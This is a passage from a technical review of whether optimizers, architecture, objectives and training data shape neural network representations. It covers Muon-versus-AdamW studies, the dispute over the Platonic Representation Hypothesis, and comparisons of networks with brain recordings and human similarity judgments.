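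In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the original could make the skull wink or open its mouth, but in the copy such changes only distorted the picture. The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues changed many weights at once in random directions. They call the copy's representation fractured, because separate parts do the same job, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

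The comparison doesn't isolate the learning rule, because the Picbreeder network also had a different objective and an architecture that grew during the search. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the open-ended search mattered more than the use of evolution. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT had to match Picbreeder images as fixed targets. NEAT produced networks with more units and connections than the originals, which may be a sign of the same disorder. Because the objective changed while the algorithm stayed the same, this result fits skepticism about the importance of learning rules better than the opposite view.

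Architecture seems to explain part of the difference too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomized its remaining weights and trained it with Adam. Some units became symmetric, but the network never matched the original. Removing units that duplicated others in the same layer also left more orderly features, and it cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods did not produce such orderly features at the same size. Each picture had a particular depth at which the results were best. Better optimizers improved the results and also reached a lower loss.

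Gradient descent can find more orderly solutions when the architecture or the objective favors them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed a network's objective by training a second network to compress its hidden activity and penalizing the first for activity that compressed badly. Gradient descent then produced more regular units. With this penalty, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems as one trained with weight decay alone.

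It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but they argue that broader training can hide fractured internal representations, as in the skull example. If so, correct answers can't show whether a model's representations are fractured. Do and colleagues studied only simple layered networks because nobody knows what a well-organized solution would look like in a transformer.

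Networks that compute the same function can differ in how much they forget when training resumes. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared a hand-built network, which computes |*x*| by adding max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), with networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent. They repeatedly retrained each network on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, and then tested it on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less, as did Picbreeder networks in similar tests with pictures.

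The hand-built network had this advantage only when the slope changed gradually, and it forgot more than the others when the new target was a sawtooth wave that broke the symmetry. Still, networks that give the same answers now can give different answers after identical further training. AI companies train language models in stages, so a difference that doesn't show after pretraining could appear later.

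### Muon and Adam in language models

Muon treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and moves the weights equally far in each of its independent directions. Suppose a common fact contributes a component of size 10 to the gradient and a rare fact contributes one of size 0.1. Gradient descent would move the weights 100 times as far for the common fact, while Muon would move them equally far for both. Adam instead rescales the update to each weight separately, so the relative size of its updates for the two facts depends on how the facts are spread across the weights.

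*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three optimizers: Muon, Adam and SGD with momentum. Each was used to train a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With all three optimizers, the model learned almost perfectly about the people who appeared often. For those who appeared rarely, Muon did much better than Adam, and Adam did better than SGD. Most of Muon's benefit came from the parts of the transformer that seem to store facts.

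These comparisons used equal numbers of training steps, so Muon may have been further along in training. In a separate run on web text, Muon reached a loss of 3.57 after 10,000 steps, while Adam reached 3.92. Wang and colleagues did compare the learning rules at equal loss in a one-layer model. Gradient descent learned common facts much better than rare ones, while Muon learned both about equally well. A simplified Adam behaved like either gradient descent or Muon, depending on how the model encoded the facts.

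Muon also spread the strength of the weights over more directions than Adam did. This seems to conflict with the finding that networks trained with Shampoo use fewer dimensions, since Shampoo and Muon make the same update when neither averages over past steps. However, Wang and colleagues measured weights while Pascanu and colleagues measured hidden activity, and the tasks were very different. The two results don't yet support a general rule about how these optimizers affect representations.

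*Nexus* (2026) compares training methods on models with 3 billion weights. AdamW averaged 37.1 percent on eight tasks, and Muon averaged 39.4 percent with a lower pretraining loss. The Nexus method did about as well as Muon on the tasks, although its loss was almost the same as AdamW's. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't fully determine what a model can do, even when the data are the same. Small gaps in loss can also have no clear effect on task scores. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), Muon and AdamW differed by 0.017 in loss on a model with 130 million weights, and Muon scored higher on four of seven tasks and AdamW on three.

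### Differences that appear after fine-tuning

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, using nearly 600 pretrained models with 30 to 600 million weights and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. It measures how well each model learned the new material and how much of its pretraining it forgot. Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss. Its models were also better after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data, but with enough pretraining data the AdamW models learned the new material with less forgetting.

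Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a quantity that the pretraining loss doesn't capture. A language model gives every possible next word a score. The margin-to-spread ratio is

(score of the correct word − average score of the wrong words) / spread of the wrong scores.

Models trained with Muon had a higher ratio of margin to spread than those trained with AdamW when pretraining data were scarce, and a lower one when data were plentiful. The margin is the correct word's score minus the average score of the wrong words, and the spread is how much the wrong words' scores vary. If the correct word scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a spread of 2, the ratio is 3. If the correct word instead scores 12 and the spread is 4, the margin is larger but the ratio is only 2, so a disturbance proportional to the spread is more likely to lift a wrong word to the top. Li and colleagues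 proved in a simplified model of memory that, after one step, gradient descent likewise gains on Muon as the number of facts grows.

Some apparent effects of optimizers come from poor settings. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports slightly worse results when fine-tuning used a different optimizer from pretraining. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) looked for this penalty in models with 1.2 billion weights by mixing AdamW and Muon steps in varying proportions. When they continued training on the original kind of text, the penalty appeared at a single fixed learning rate but disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination. Matching the optimizers reduced forgetting but did not improve the final scores.

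### How optimizer, seed and data compare

A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so variation between seeds is the baseline for judging differences between learning rules.

The BERT runs that Hubinger cited are the classic demonstration of how large this variation can be. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported in 2019 that they had fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier. On sentences like those in training, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. The training data evidently did not determine whether a model would use word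 order, so that depended on chance.

The optimizer can affect how much a trained network depends on the random seed. Wang and colleagues found that the balance of the weights hardly changed across ten seeds when networks were trained with Muon, but varied considerably with Adam.

Zhao and colleagues used the same scale to measure the effects of optimizer, seed and amount of data. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three fine-tuning runs.

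| Pretraining optimizer | Fine-tuning optimizer | 24 billion tokens of pretraining | 193 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 22.0 ± 0.4 |
| AdamW | Muon | 17.2 ± 0.6 | 21.9 ± 0.4 |
| Muon | AdamW | 17.0 ± 0.3 | 24.7 ± 0.3 |
| Muon | Muon | 18.8 ± 0.2 | 27.6 ± 0.2 |

With AdamW in both stages, training on eight times as much text added 6.2 points. Switching from AdamW to Muon in both stages added 3.0 points with the smaller amount of text and 5.6 with the larger. The optimizer's effect was therefore smaller than the data's but comparable to it, and much larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs.

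This is only a partial test of the weak claim. Zhao and colleagues changed the amount of text but not its content, and the repeated runs don't cover chance variation in pretraining. The models trained with Muon also had a lower pretraining loss, so part of their lead comes from learning the same material better. The scores measure ability, and a model could gain several points without changing what it prefers.

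### Whether the differences shrink with scale and training time

Defenders of the skeptical view can reply that these effects are limited to small or unfinished models. Simon and colleagues do report that common patterns have appeared across networks as deep learning has grown, but they add that practice has also converged over the same period. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for large language models, so some of the similarity between these models may come from a shared learning rule.

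Some differences between optimizers are smaller in larger or more extensively pretrained models. Li and colleagues found that Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank as models grew. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW added 3.0 points for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights but less than 0.1 for the more extensively pretrained Qwen3 with 14 billion. The two optimizers also gave similar results in reinforcement learning on math problems.

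Other differences between optimizers grow with scale. As the table shows, the gap between using Muon throughout and using AdamW throughout nearly doubled with more pretraining text. Li and colleagues found that AdamW overtook Muon sooner in larger models. When they fine-tuned on math questions, this happened at 320 tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights and at 10 for those with 600 million. At equal fine-tuning loss, Muon's extra forgetting also increased with model size.

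The results of these two studies conflict on which optimizer is better for pretraining. Zhao and colleagues' Muon models still outperformed their AdamW models at about 160 tokens per weight, a ratio at which Li and colleagues' trend would favor AdamW. The conflict may arise because one study measured benchmark scores after broad instruction training and the other measured losses after fine-tuning on single datasets. Neither study supports a general rule that optimizers matter less at scale, and the models in both were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

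Longer training doesn't reliably remove the differences either. In Wang and colleagues' one-layer model, the imbalance between common and rare facts fades once the model has learned them all well. A language model may never learn all its facts well, because a larger body of text also contains new rare facts.

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, found a difference between Adam and SGD that appeared only late in training. They trained an image network for 4,000 passes through its data, continuing long after it had fitted nearly every training image, and used CKA to measure how similar each layer was to itself at earlier times. With Adam, the first layer ended up more like its random starting state than like its state when the network generalized best. This did not happen with SGD, and they traced the effect to the way Adam rescales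 gradients. It did not happen in a vision transformer either, so the optimizer's effect depended on the architecture.

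## Surveys of convergence across many trained models

Researchers can also compare models that other people have already trained. They give every model the same inputs and measure how similar the internal activity is. Such surveys cover far more architectures, datasets and objectives than one laboratory could cover by training its own models. But because the researchers don't control the training, the models usually differ in several aspects of it at once.

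### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and a sentence about the same event are two shadows of it, and Huh and colleagues expect capable models to represent the event similarly whether they were trained on images or text.

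"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models. It counted how many of 19 benchmark tasks each model could solve, then measured how many of the ten nearest neighbors of each of 1,000 photographs two models shared. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another more than weak models did.

The other test gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The score measured how many of a picture's nearest neighbors had captions that were also nearest neighbors of its own caption. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The score reached only 0.16, or about 1.6 matches in every ten neighbors. Randomly paired captions would give about 0.1 in every ten for any one pair of layers. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

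Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Each added task or training example rules out some representations, so a model that must do many things has fewer solutions left. In the two-weight model, a second training example had this effect. The second cause is capacity. If there is a best representation, large models are more likely to be able to express it, while small ones may settle on different approximations. But a large model could also fit the same data in many complicated ways, so the third cause they suggest is a bias toward simple solutions, which they expect to grow with model size.

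The number of tasks depends on the data and objective, while capacity comes from the architecture. The learning rule could most easily affect the bias toward simplicity, but Mingard and colleagues' experiments suggest that most of this bias comes from how an architecture maps weights to functions.

Huh and colleagues also work out an idealized case. A contrastive model learns to tell observations that occur close together from randomly chosen pairs. Its loss is lowest when, for any two observations *a* and *b*,

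*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] + a constant,

where *f*(*a*) is the model's activity for *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If each occurs 10 percent of the time and both occur together 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and its logarithm is about 1.6. If they are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Suppose every event had exactly one photograph and one description. Photographs and descriptions would then have the same ratios, and models trained on either would arrive at the same similarities.

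This derivation supports the skeptical view of learning rules, because any rule that reached the lowest loss would produce the same similarities. But it assumes that training reaches the lowest loss, and that photographs and descriptions preserve all the information about an event. Real photographs and descriptions leave some out, and Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. More detailed captions did raise the agreement between language and vision models, as one would expect if missing information lowers it.

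Huh and colleagues also note that robotics does not yet show the same convergence, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may never converge. They add that researchers may be producing some of the similarity by aiming for human-like systems and choosing designs that suit the available hardware. The result also depended on the measure. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind, so Huh and colleagues relied on shared neighbors. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

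### The dispute over what converges

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, when a layer is wide, with many units compared with the number of inputs, CKA is well above zero even for two unrelated tables of random numbers. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score highly by chance. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs.

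Their correction measures how high the score would be by luck. They shuffle the captions so that pictures no longer go with their own, recompute the best match over all layers, and repeat this many times. The threshold is the value that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. Then

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold.

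Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for shared neighbors it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two models with the same distances must also have the same neighbors.

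In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues challenged the evidence from neighbors as well. They found that agreement between vision and language models collapsed on much larger sets of pictures unless the number of neighbors grew in proportion, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) proposed an explanation for why models can agree on which objects are neighbors without agreeing on the distances between them. They assumed that every model encodes an object as a sum of a few attributes, such as furry, four-legged and alive for a dog. Objects that share many attributes will then be neighbors in any good model, but the distances can differ because each model may give the attributes different strengths. In support, they found that models agreed more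 about common English words than rare ones, as expected if scarce data makes representations noisier. They named the training procedure as one source of differences between models but did not test it separately from architecture.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the comparison between shared neighbors and CKA changed two things at once, because shared neighbors are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, this overlap also tended to rise with model size, and across the 204 pairs it correlated almost perfectly with neighbor overlap (0.968).

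Next, You and colleagues gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At a moderate setting, a link that was 10 percent longer in one model counted for about 39 percent of a perfect match. Scores fell to 39 percent of their original level for neighbors and 35 percent for trees, and stricter settings also flattened the trend with model size. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

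In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reopened the question of distances. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the calibration threshold follows the highest chance level anywhere in the two models, which may not belong to the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best match is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, which gives a calibrated score of 0.29. If a larger model's best match is 0.6 but an unrelated layer raises the threshold to 0.5, the calibrated score drops to 0.2 even though the best match improved.

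Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between model size and the best CKA score over all layers.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. The threshold is a fair test of whether two models share anything, but a calibrated best match does not reliably show whether larger models share more.

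This does not establish that distances converge. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA came in only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The results also depend on how researchers normalize the activity before comparing it. With a simpler normalization, both CKA and neighbor overlap at the middle layers of BLOOMZ fell as the models grew. Global convergence therefore remains open, and the trend in shared neighbors is less secure than it first appeared.

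Shi and colleagues also reinterpret the other two results. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and about 88 percent of the links that the models shared were of this kind, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbor measure. They attribute the collapse on larger sets to a stricter test, since adding pictures brings the ten nearest ones closer and models must then agree on finer distinctions. Going from 256 to 16,384 pictures cut the typical overlap between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085, but copies of one Pythia model trained from different random seeds lost almost none of their overlap. Models that share their data, objective, architecture and learning rule can evidently agree in fine detail, while vision and language models agree mainly on coarser groupings.

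### Universal dimensions in 162 vision models

A single similarity score can't show what models have in common. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) therefore broke each model's representation into parts and checked which parts recur across models. The study showed 162 vision models 22,248 pictures of 1,854 object types and recorded the activity in each model's second-to-last layer. It then computed how similar each model's activity was for every pair of pictures, and approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a value of zero or more. One dimension might have high values for animals, another for red things.

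Mahner and colleagues scored 8,100 dimensions, 50 from each of 162 models. They matched each dimension with a counterpart in every other model, measured how well the two agreed, corrected for chance, and averaged the results. A score of 1 would mean that every other model had exactly the same dimension. The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed with each other at about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64 percent of the realistic maximum.

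When people looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension, they could interpret nearly all the universal dimensions, which mostly grouped objects by meaning. They found no pattern in 78 percent of the least universal ones. Yet the universal dimensions contributed barely more than the others to a model's own pattern of similarities. A large part of what each model represents is therefore specific to that model.

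Mahner and colleagues then averaged each model's 50 scores and looked for the part of training that made models more or less universal. Omega squared (ω²) estimates the share of the variation between models that a grouping explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| What varied | What stayed the same | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Task and images | 64 | Not significant (*p* = 0.33, ω² = 0.07) |
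| Type of visual task | Architecture and images | 23 | Significant (*p* < 0.001, ω² = 0.60) |
| Method of learning without labels | Architecture and images | 10 | Not significant after correction (*p* = 0.065) |
| Learning from pictures, captions or both | Type of architecture and dataset | 9 | Not significant (*p* = 0.43, ω² = 0.38) |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | Matched architectures | 12 | Not significant (*p* > 0.99) |
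| Collection of captioned web pictures | Architecture and objective | 7 | Less variation than in random groups of seven (*p* = 0.009) |

Mahner and colleagues conclude in their abstract that differences in architecture, objective and training data do not explain universality. This is hard to reconcile with their comparison of 23 networks that had the same architecture and learned from the same images but were trained on different tasks. Some learned to recognize objects and scenes, while others learned tasks such as estimating three-dimensional shape or removing noise. The type of task explained an estimated 60% of the variance in universality (ω² = 0.60), and the networks trained to recognize things were the most universal. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge this effect but give it little weight because all 23 networks scored low. The average scores for the four types of task ranged from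 0.05 to 0.12, while the median for all 162 models was 0.22.

The low scores could equally be evidence that the objective matters, since Mahner and colleagues attribute them to the narrowness of the training tasks. The other comparisons of objectives involved only nine or ten models, too few to rule out a sizable effect. The table better supports the view that the objective makes a large difference between tasks as different as object recognition and noise removal, and perhaps a small one among the objectives people use for general-purpose vision models.

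The findings on data also cover a narrow range of datasets. The larger ImageNet is an expanded version of the smaller one, and the seven web collections all contain captioned pictures from the internet. Architecture may still affect representations in ways the score does not capture. The score measures how much a model has in common with the other 161 on average, and two models can have equal averages while sharing different dimensions with different models.

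Models with higher universality scores better predicted both neural activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76). This fits Chen and Bonner's earlier findings on human visual cortex. Mahner and colleagues suggest that models and brains share these dimensions because both reflect the same visual world.

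### Similar activity, different answers

Similarity scores don't show what a network's activity represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a network responds the same way to horses and to dimly lit cows, its activity could mean "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow", and a correlation-based score can't distinguish the two. The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task.

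In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and the avoidance of popular misconceptions, and also compared them with untrained versions. In the main group of 14 models, the average CKA between two models was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The shared-neighbor measure was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained ones.

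Training had thus made these models less alike. Untrained transformers probably score high because they all combine the words of a prompt in much the same way, so prompts that share many words produce similar activity in each of them. Huh and colleagues' claim concerns how trained models change as they improve, so the high untrained baseline doesn't refute it. But because the trained models score below that baseline, their similarity is not evidence of shared learning.

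Usama and Chang next sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. CKA was higher on problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on those that at least ten solved (0.830). It was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest, but did not test, that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work in similar ways because it has few correct methods.

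The similarity was concentrated in the early layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models apparently encode a question in similar ways and then process it differently.

They also tested whether the models share information about their own correctness. A classifier trained on one model correctly predicted whether another's answers were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from a model changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of its answers, depending on the problems tested. So the models hardly used it, though they shared little of it to begin with.

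These CKA scores are not calibrated, and the groups of easy and hard problems had only 224 and 201 members, few enough that the models' width could inflate the scores. However, the groups are almost equal in size, and agreement measured by shared neighbors was also higher on hard problems. Usama and Chang examined the models' answers and internal activity rather than the steps of their reasoning, so "disagreement in reasoning" is partly an inference. Still, their results are a practical example of the problem with readout weights, which is that two systems can encode a question in much the same way and respond to it differently.

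### How the surveyed models learned

Huh and colleagues describe their models as differing in architecture, objective and data, and never mention the learning rule. Of their 78 vision models, 49 had the same architecture and objective but different training images, some of them synthetic. The 2026 studies that revisited their results used vision transformers and standard language model families. Mahner and colleagues grouped their models by architecture, objective and data, and Usama and Chang compared 16 transformers. People train all these kinds of models with backpropagation and a gradient-based optimizer. None of the surveys reports including a network trained with feedback alignment, predictive coding or a Hebbian rule.

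As in the two-weight model, runs that share a learning rule can agree perfectly on a solution that another rule would not reach. Similarities between the surveyed models may therefore come from the world they all learned about or from the gradient descent they all used. The surveys are evidence that some shared structure persists across architectures and datasets, but they can't show whether it would persist under a different learning rule.

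These surveys contain some variation between optimizers. Convolutional networks are usually trained with SGD and transformers with a form of Adam, so Mahner and colleagues' comparison of architectures was probably also a rough comparison of optimizers. It found no significant difference in universality, but architecture and optimizer changed together, so an effect of one could have hidden an effect of the other.

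Shi and colleagues also trained their own networks, beginning with linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. As in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the data do not determine the distances between the compressed inputs. With plain gradient descent, independently trained autoencoders kept differences that came from their initial weights, and none of the 48 pairs met a strict standard of agreement under CKA at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. In these autoencoders, more data could not replace weight decay, which counts here as a change of objective rather than of learning rule.

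In a further experiment on image classifiers, Shi and colleagues did vary the learning rule. They trained the final part of each network either with momentum or with a close approximation to gradient descent in infinitely small steps. When training started from small or balanced weights, momentum made the distances in independently trained networks differ more in all eight tests. Agreement on neighbors was more robust. Contrary to Shi and colleagues' own prediction, it held in all 96 pairs of networks trained on 250,000 images without weight decay. Neighbor overlap may therefore make learning rules look more alike than they are. Both rules in this experiment also follow the gradient.

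## Comparisons with brains and human judgments: the effect of training data

The surveyed networks learned by gradient descent, but the human brain may not, so comparing networks with people can add to what the surveys found. These comparisons also address the effect of the training photographs, which Kunin and colleagues kept the same when they changed the learning rule. Other groups have changed the photographs, but almost always with gradient descent as the only learning rule.

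### Which picture is the odd one out

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with people's judgments of similarity, mainly using a task in which people saw three pictures and picked the one least like the other two. The data contain 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. Some sets have no obvious answer, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because people disagree, no model could match more than about 67 percent of the choices, while guessing would match 33 percent.

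A network can do this task without extra training. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the network's activations for the two pictures in each pair, and counted the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's choice. If the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra, the network's choice is the candelabra.

Networks' accuracy on ImageNet was only weakly correlated (0.10) with how often they made the same choices as people. Networks trained on the same objective agreed with people about equally often whatever their architecture or number of weights, but agreement varied substantially when the architecture was the same and the objective differed. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to tell different pictures apart agreed with people more often than those that only learned to match altered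 copies of the same picture, even though the second group was more accurate on ImageNet.

Models trained on captioned web pictures, or on one very large labeled collection, came closer to human choices than models trained on ImageNet. This advantage was consistent only after the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each model's activity to some of the human choices and tested it on other pictures. The models with this advantage then all scored between 60 and 61.5 percent, even though the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so quantity alone apparently made little difference within that range. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because learning from captions is a different objective from learning from labels.

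Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, later collected new choices from people that required either broad or fine distinctions. Networks and people disagreed most when the three pictures came from very different categories. In these cases, existing networks matched only 36 to 57 percent of people's majority choices, while people agreed with one another 62 percent of the time. One image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. Most networks trained on labels or captions did well at distinguishing one category from another.

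The researchers then fitted a "teacher" model to human choices, used it to label many ImageNet triplets, and fine-tuned other networks to reproduce those labels. The fine-tuned networks matched 66 to 69 percent of majority choices on the broad distinctions. They also became more similar to one another, and in 32 of 40 tests they got better at recognizing categories from a single example of each.

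New labels and a new objective were enough to make these networks organize pictures more as people do, without a new kind of learning rule. However, people don't learn to see by studying millions of other people's similarity judgments, and this experiment doesn't rule out that a different learning rule could extract the same organization from ordinary visual experience.

### One network, different pictures

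A cleaner way to test the effect of the data is to train the same network with the same objective on different pictures. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, did this with a network that learned to tell individual pictures apart without labels. They trained versions on ImageNet, a second set of object photographs, scenes, faces, and mixtures of objects, scenes and faces. They then used each version to predict how similar the brain's responses to different objects would be, in early visual areas and in two later regions.

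The choice of training pictures made very little difference to the correlation with the brain data, which changed on average by less than 0.044 compared with the version trained on ImageNet. The exception was the network trained only on faces, whose correlation fell by as much as 0.2 on a test with objects in different orientations. On another test, with 72 everyday objects, even this network did as well as the ImageNet version in the most advanced region. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* similarly reports that, with the same architecture, networks trained on varied objects or places predicted specialized visual regions better than networks trained only on faces.

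Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) used training pictures that differed far more. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, the published version of *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, they trained three identical networks on 10 million pictures each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. In other runs, they varied the size of the network and the amount of training.

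They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people and magnetic recordings of four. The overall score is the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. The spatial score measures whether deeper layers match regions farther from V1, and the temporal score measures whether they match later brain responses.

| What changed | Overall score | Spatial score | Temporal score |
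|---|---|---|---|
| Training, from none to complete | Rose from 0.03 to 0.09 | Rose from below zero to about 0.4 | Rose from below zero to 0.96 |
| Size, from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights | Rose from 0.096 to 0.107 | Rose, with more noise | Rose, with more noise |
| Everyday photographs instead of satellite or cell images | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The type of picture used in training affected how well the networks matched every brain region the researchers examined, from V1 to the prefrontal cortex. Network size mattered mainly in the higher regions, and a fiftyfold increase added only 0.011 to the overall score. The networks matched early visual areas soon after training began but needed much more training to match prefrontal areas.

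Yet training on satellite or cell images also raised all three scores, so a network can acquire some of what it shares with the brain without training on everyday scenes. Everyday photographs may have an advantage partly because the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday photographs, as Raugel and colleagues acknowledge. They also can't tell whether the advantage comes from simple properties, such as natural colors and textures, or from the objects and scenes themselves.

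The two studies are compatible, because satellite images differ from everyday photographs much more than scenes differ from objects. As in the two-weight model, the size of the data's effect depends on how widely the data vary. The effect seems to be small among ordinary, varied photographs. Kunin and colleagues found that switching between accurate learning rules also had little effect, but they used different neurons and a different measure, so we can't tell from these results which effect is smaller.

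### What a fitted mapping can hide

The small differences may partly reflect how researchers compare networks with brains. Konkle and Alvarez fitted a weighted combination of network units to each voxel before comparing similarities. This dramatically improved the scores of untrained networks, and they wondered whether the method was too flexible. Without the fitting, networks trained to name categories matched the most advanced region better than networks trained without labels did when objects appeared in different orientations. The fitted scores had hidden this difference between objectives.

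Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) found something similar with human judgments. Fitting a linear transformation reduced the differences between networks trained with different objectives, but networks trained on different datasets still differed clearly.

Comparisons of many finished models face the same problem. In *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, Conwell and colleagues (2021) used 72 networks to predict activity in 16 regions of the human visual system. Even large differences in architecture, such as having no convolutions, had very little effect. The training task had a clear effect, and networks that learned to categorize or learned without labels did relatively well. Reweighting each network's features improved the predictions substantially, and the improvement carried over to thousands of new images, so it was not simply overfitting. But a mapping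 that generalizes well can still hide how differently two networks arrange the same information. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) extended controlled comparisons to 224 models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains*.

*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) reports that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data organize their intermediate layers in drastically different ways, even when they predict brain activity about equally well. The layers of one model trained on captions followed the order of the brain's visual areas, while those of some models trained to classify or segment images did not.

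### More pictures do not always help

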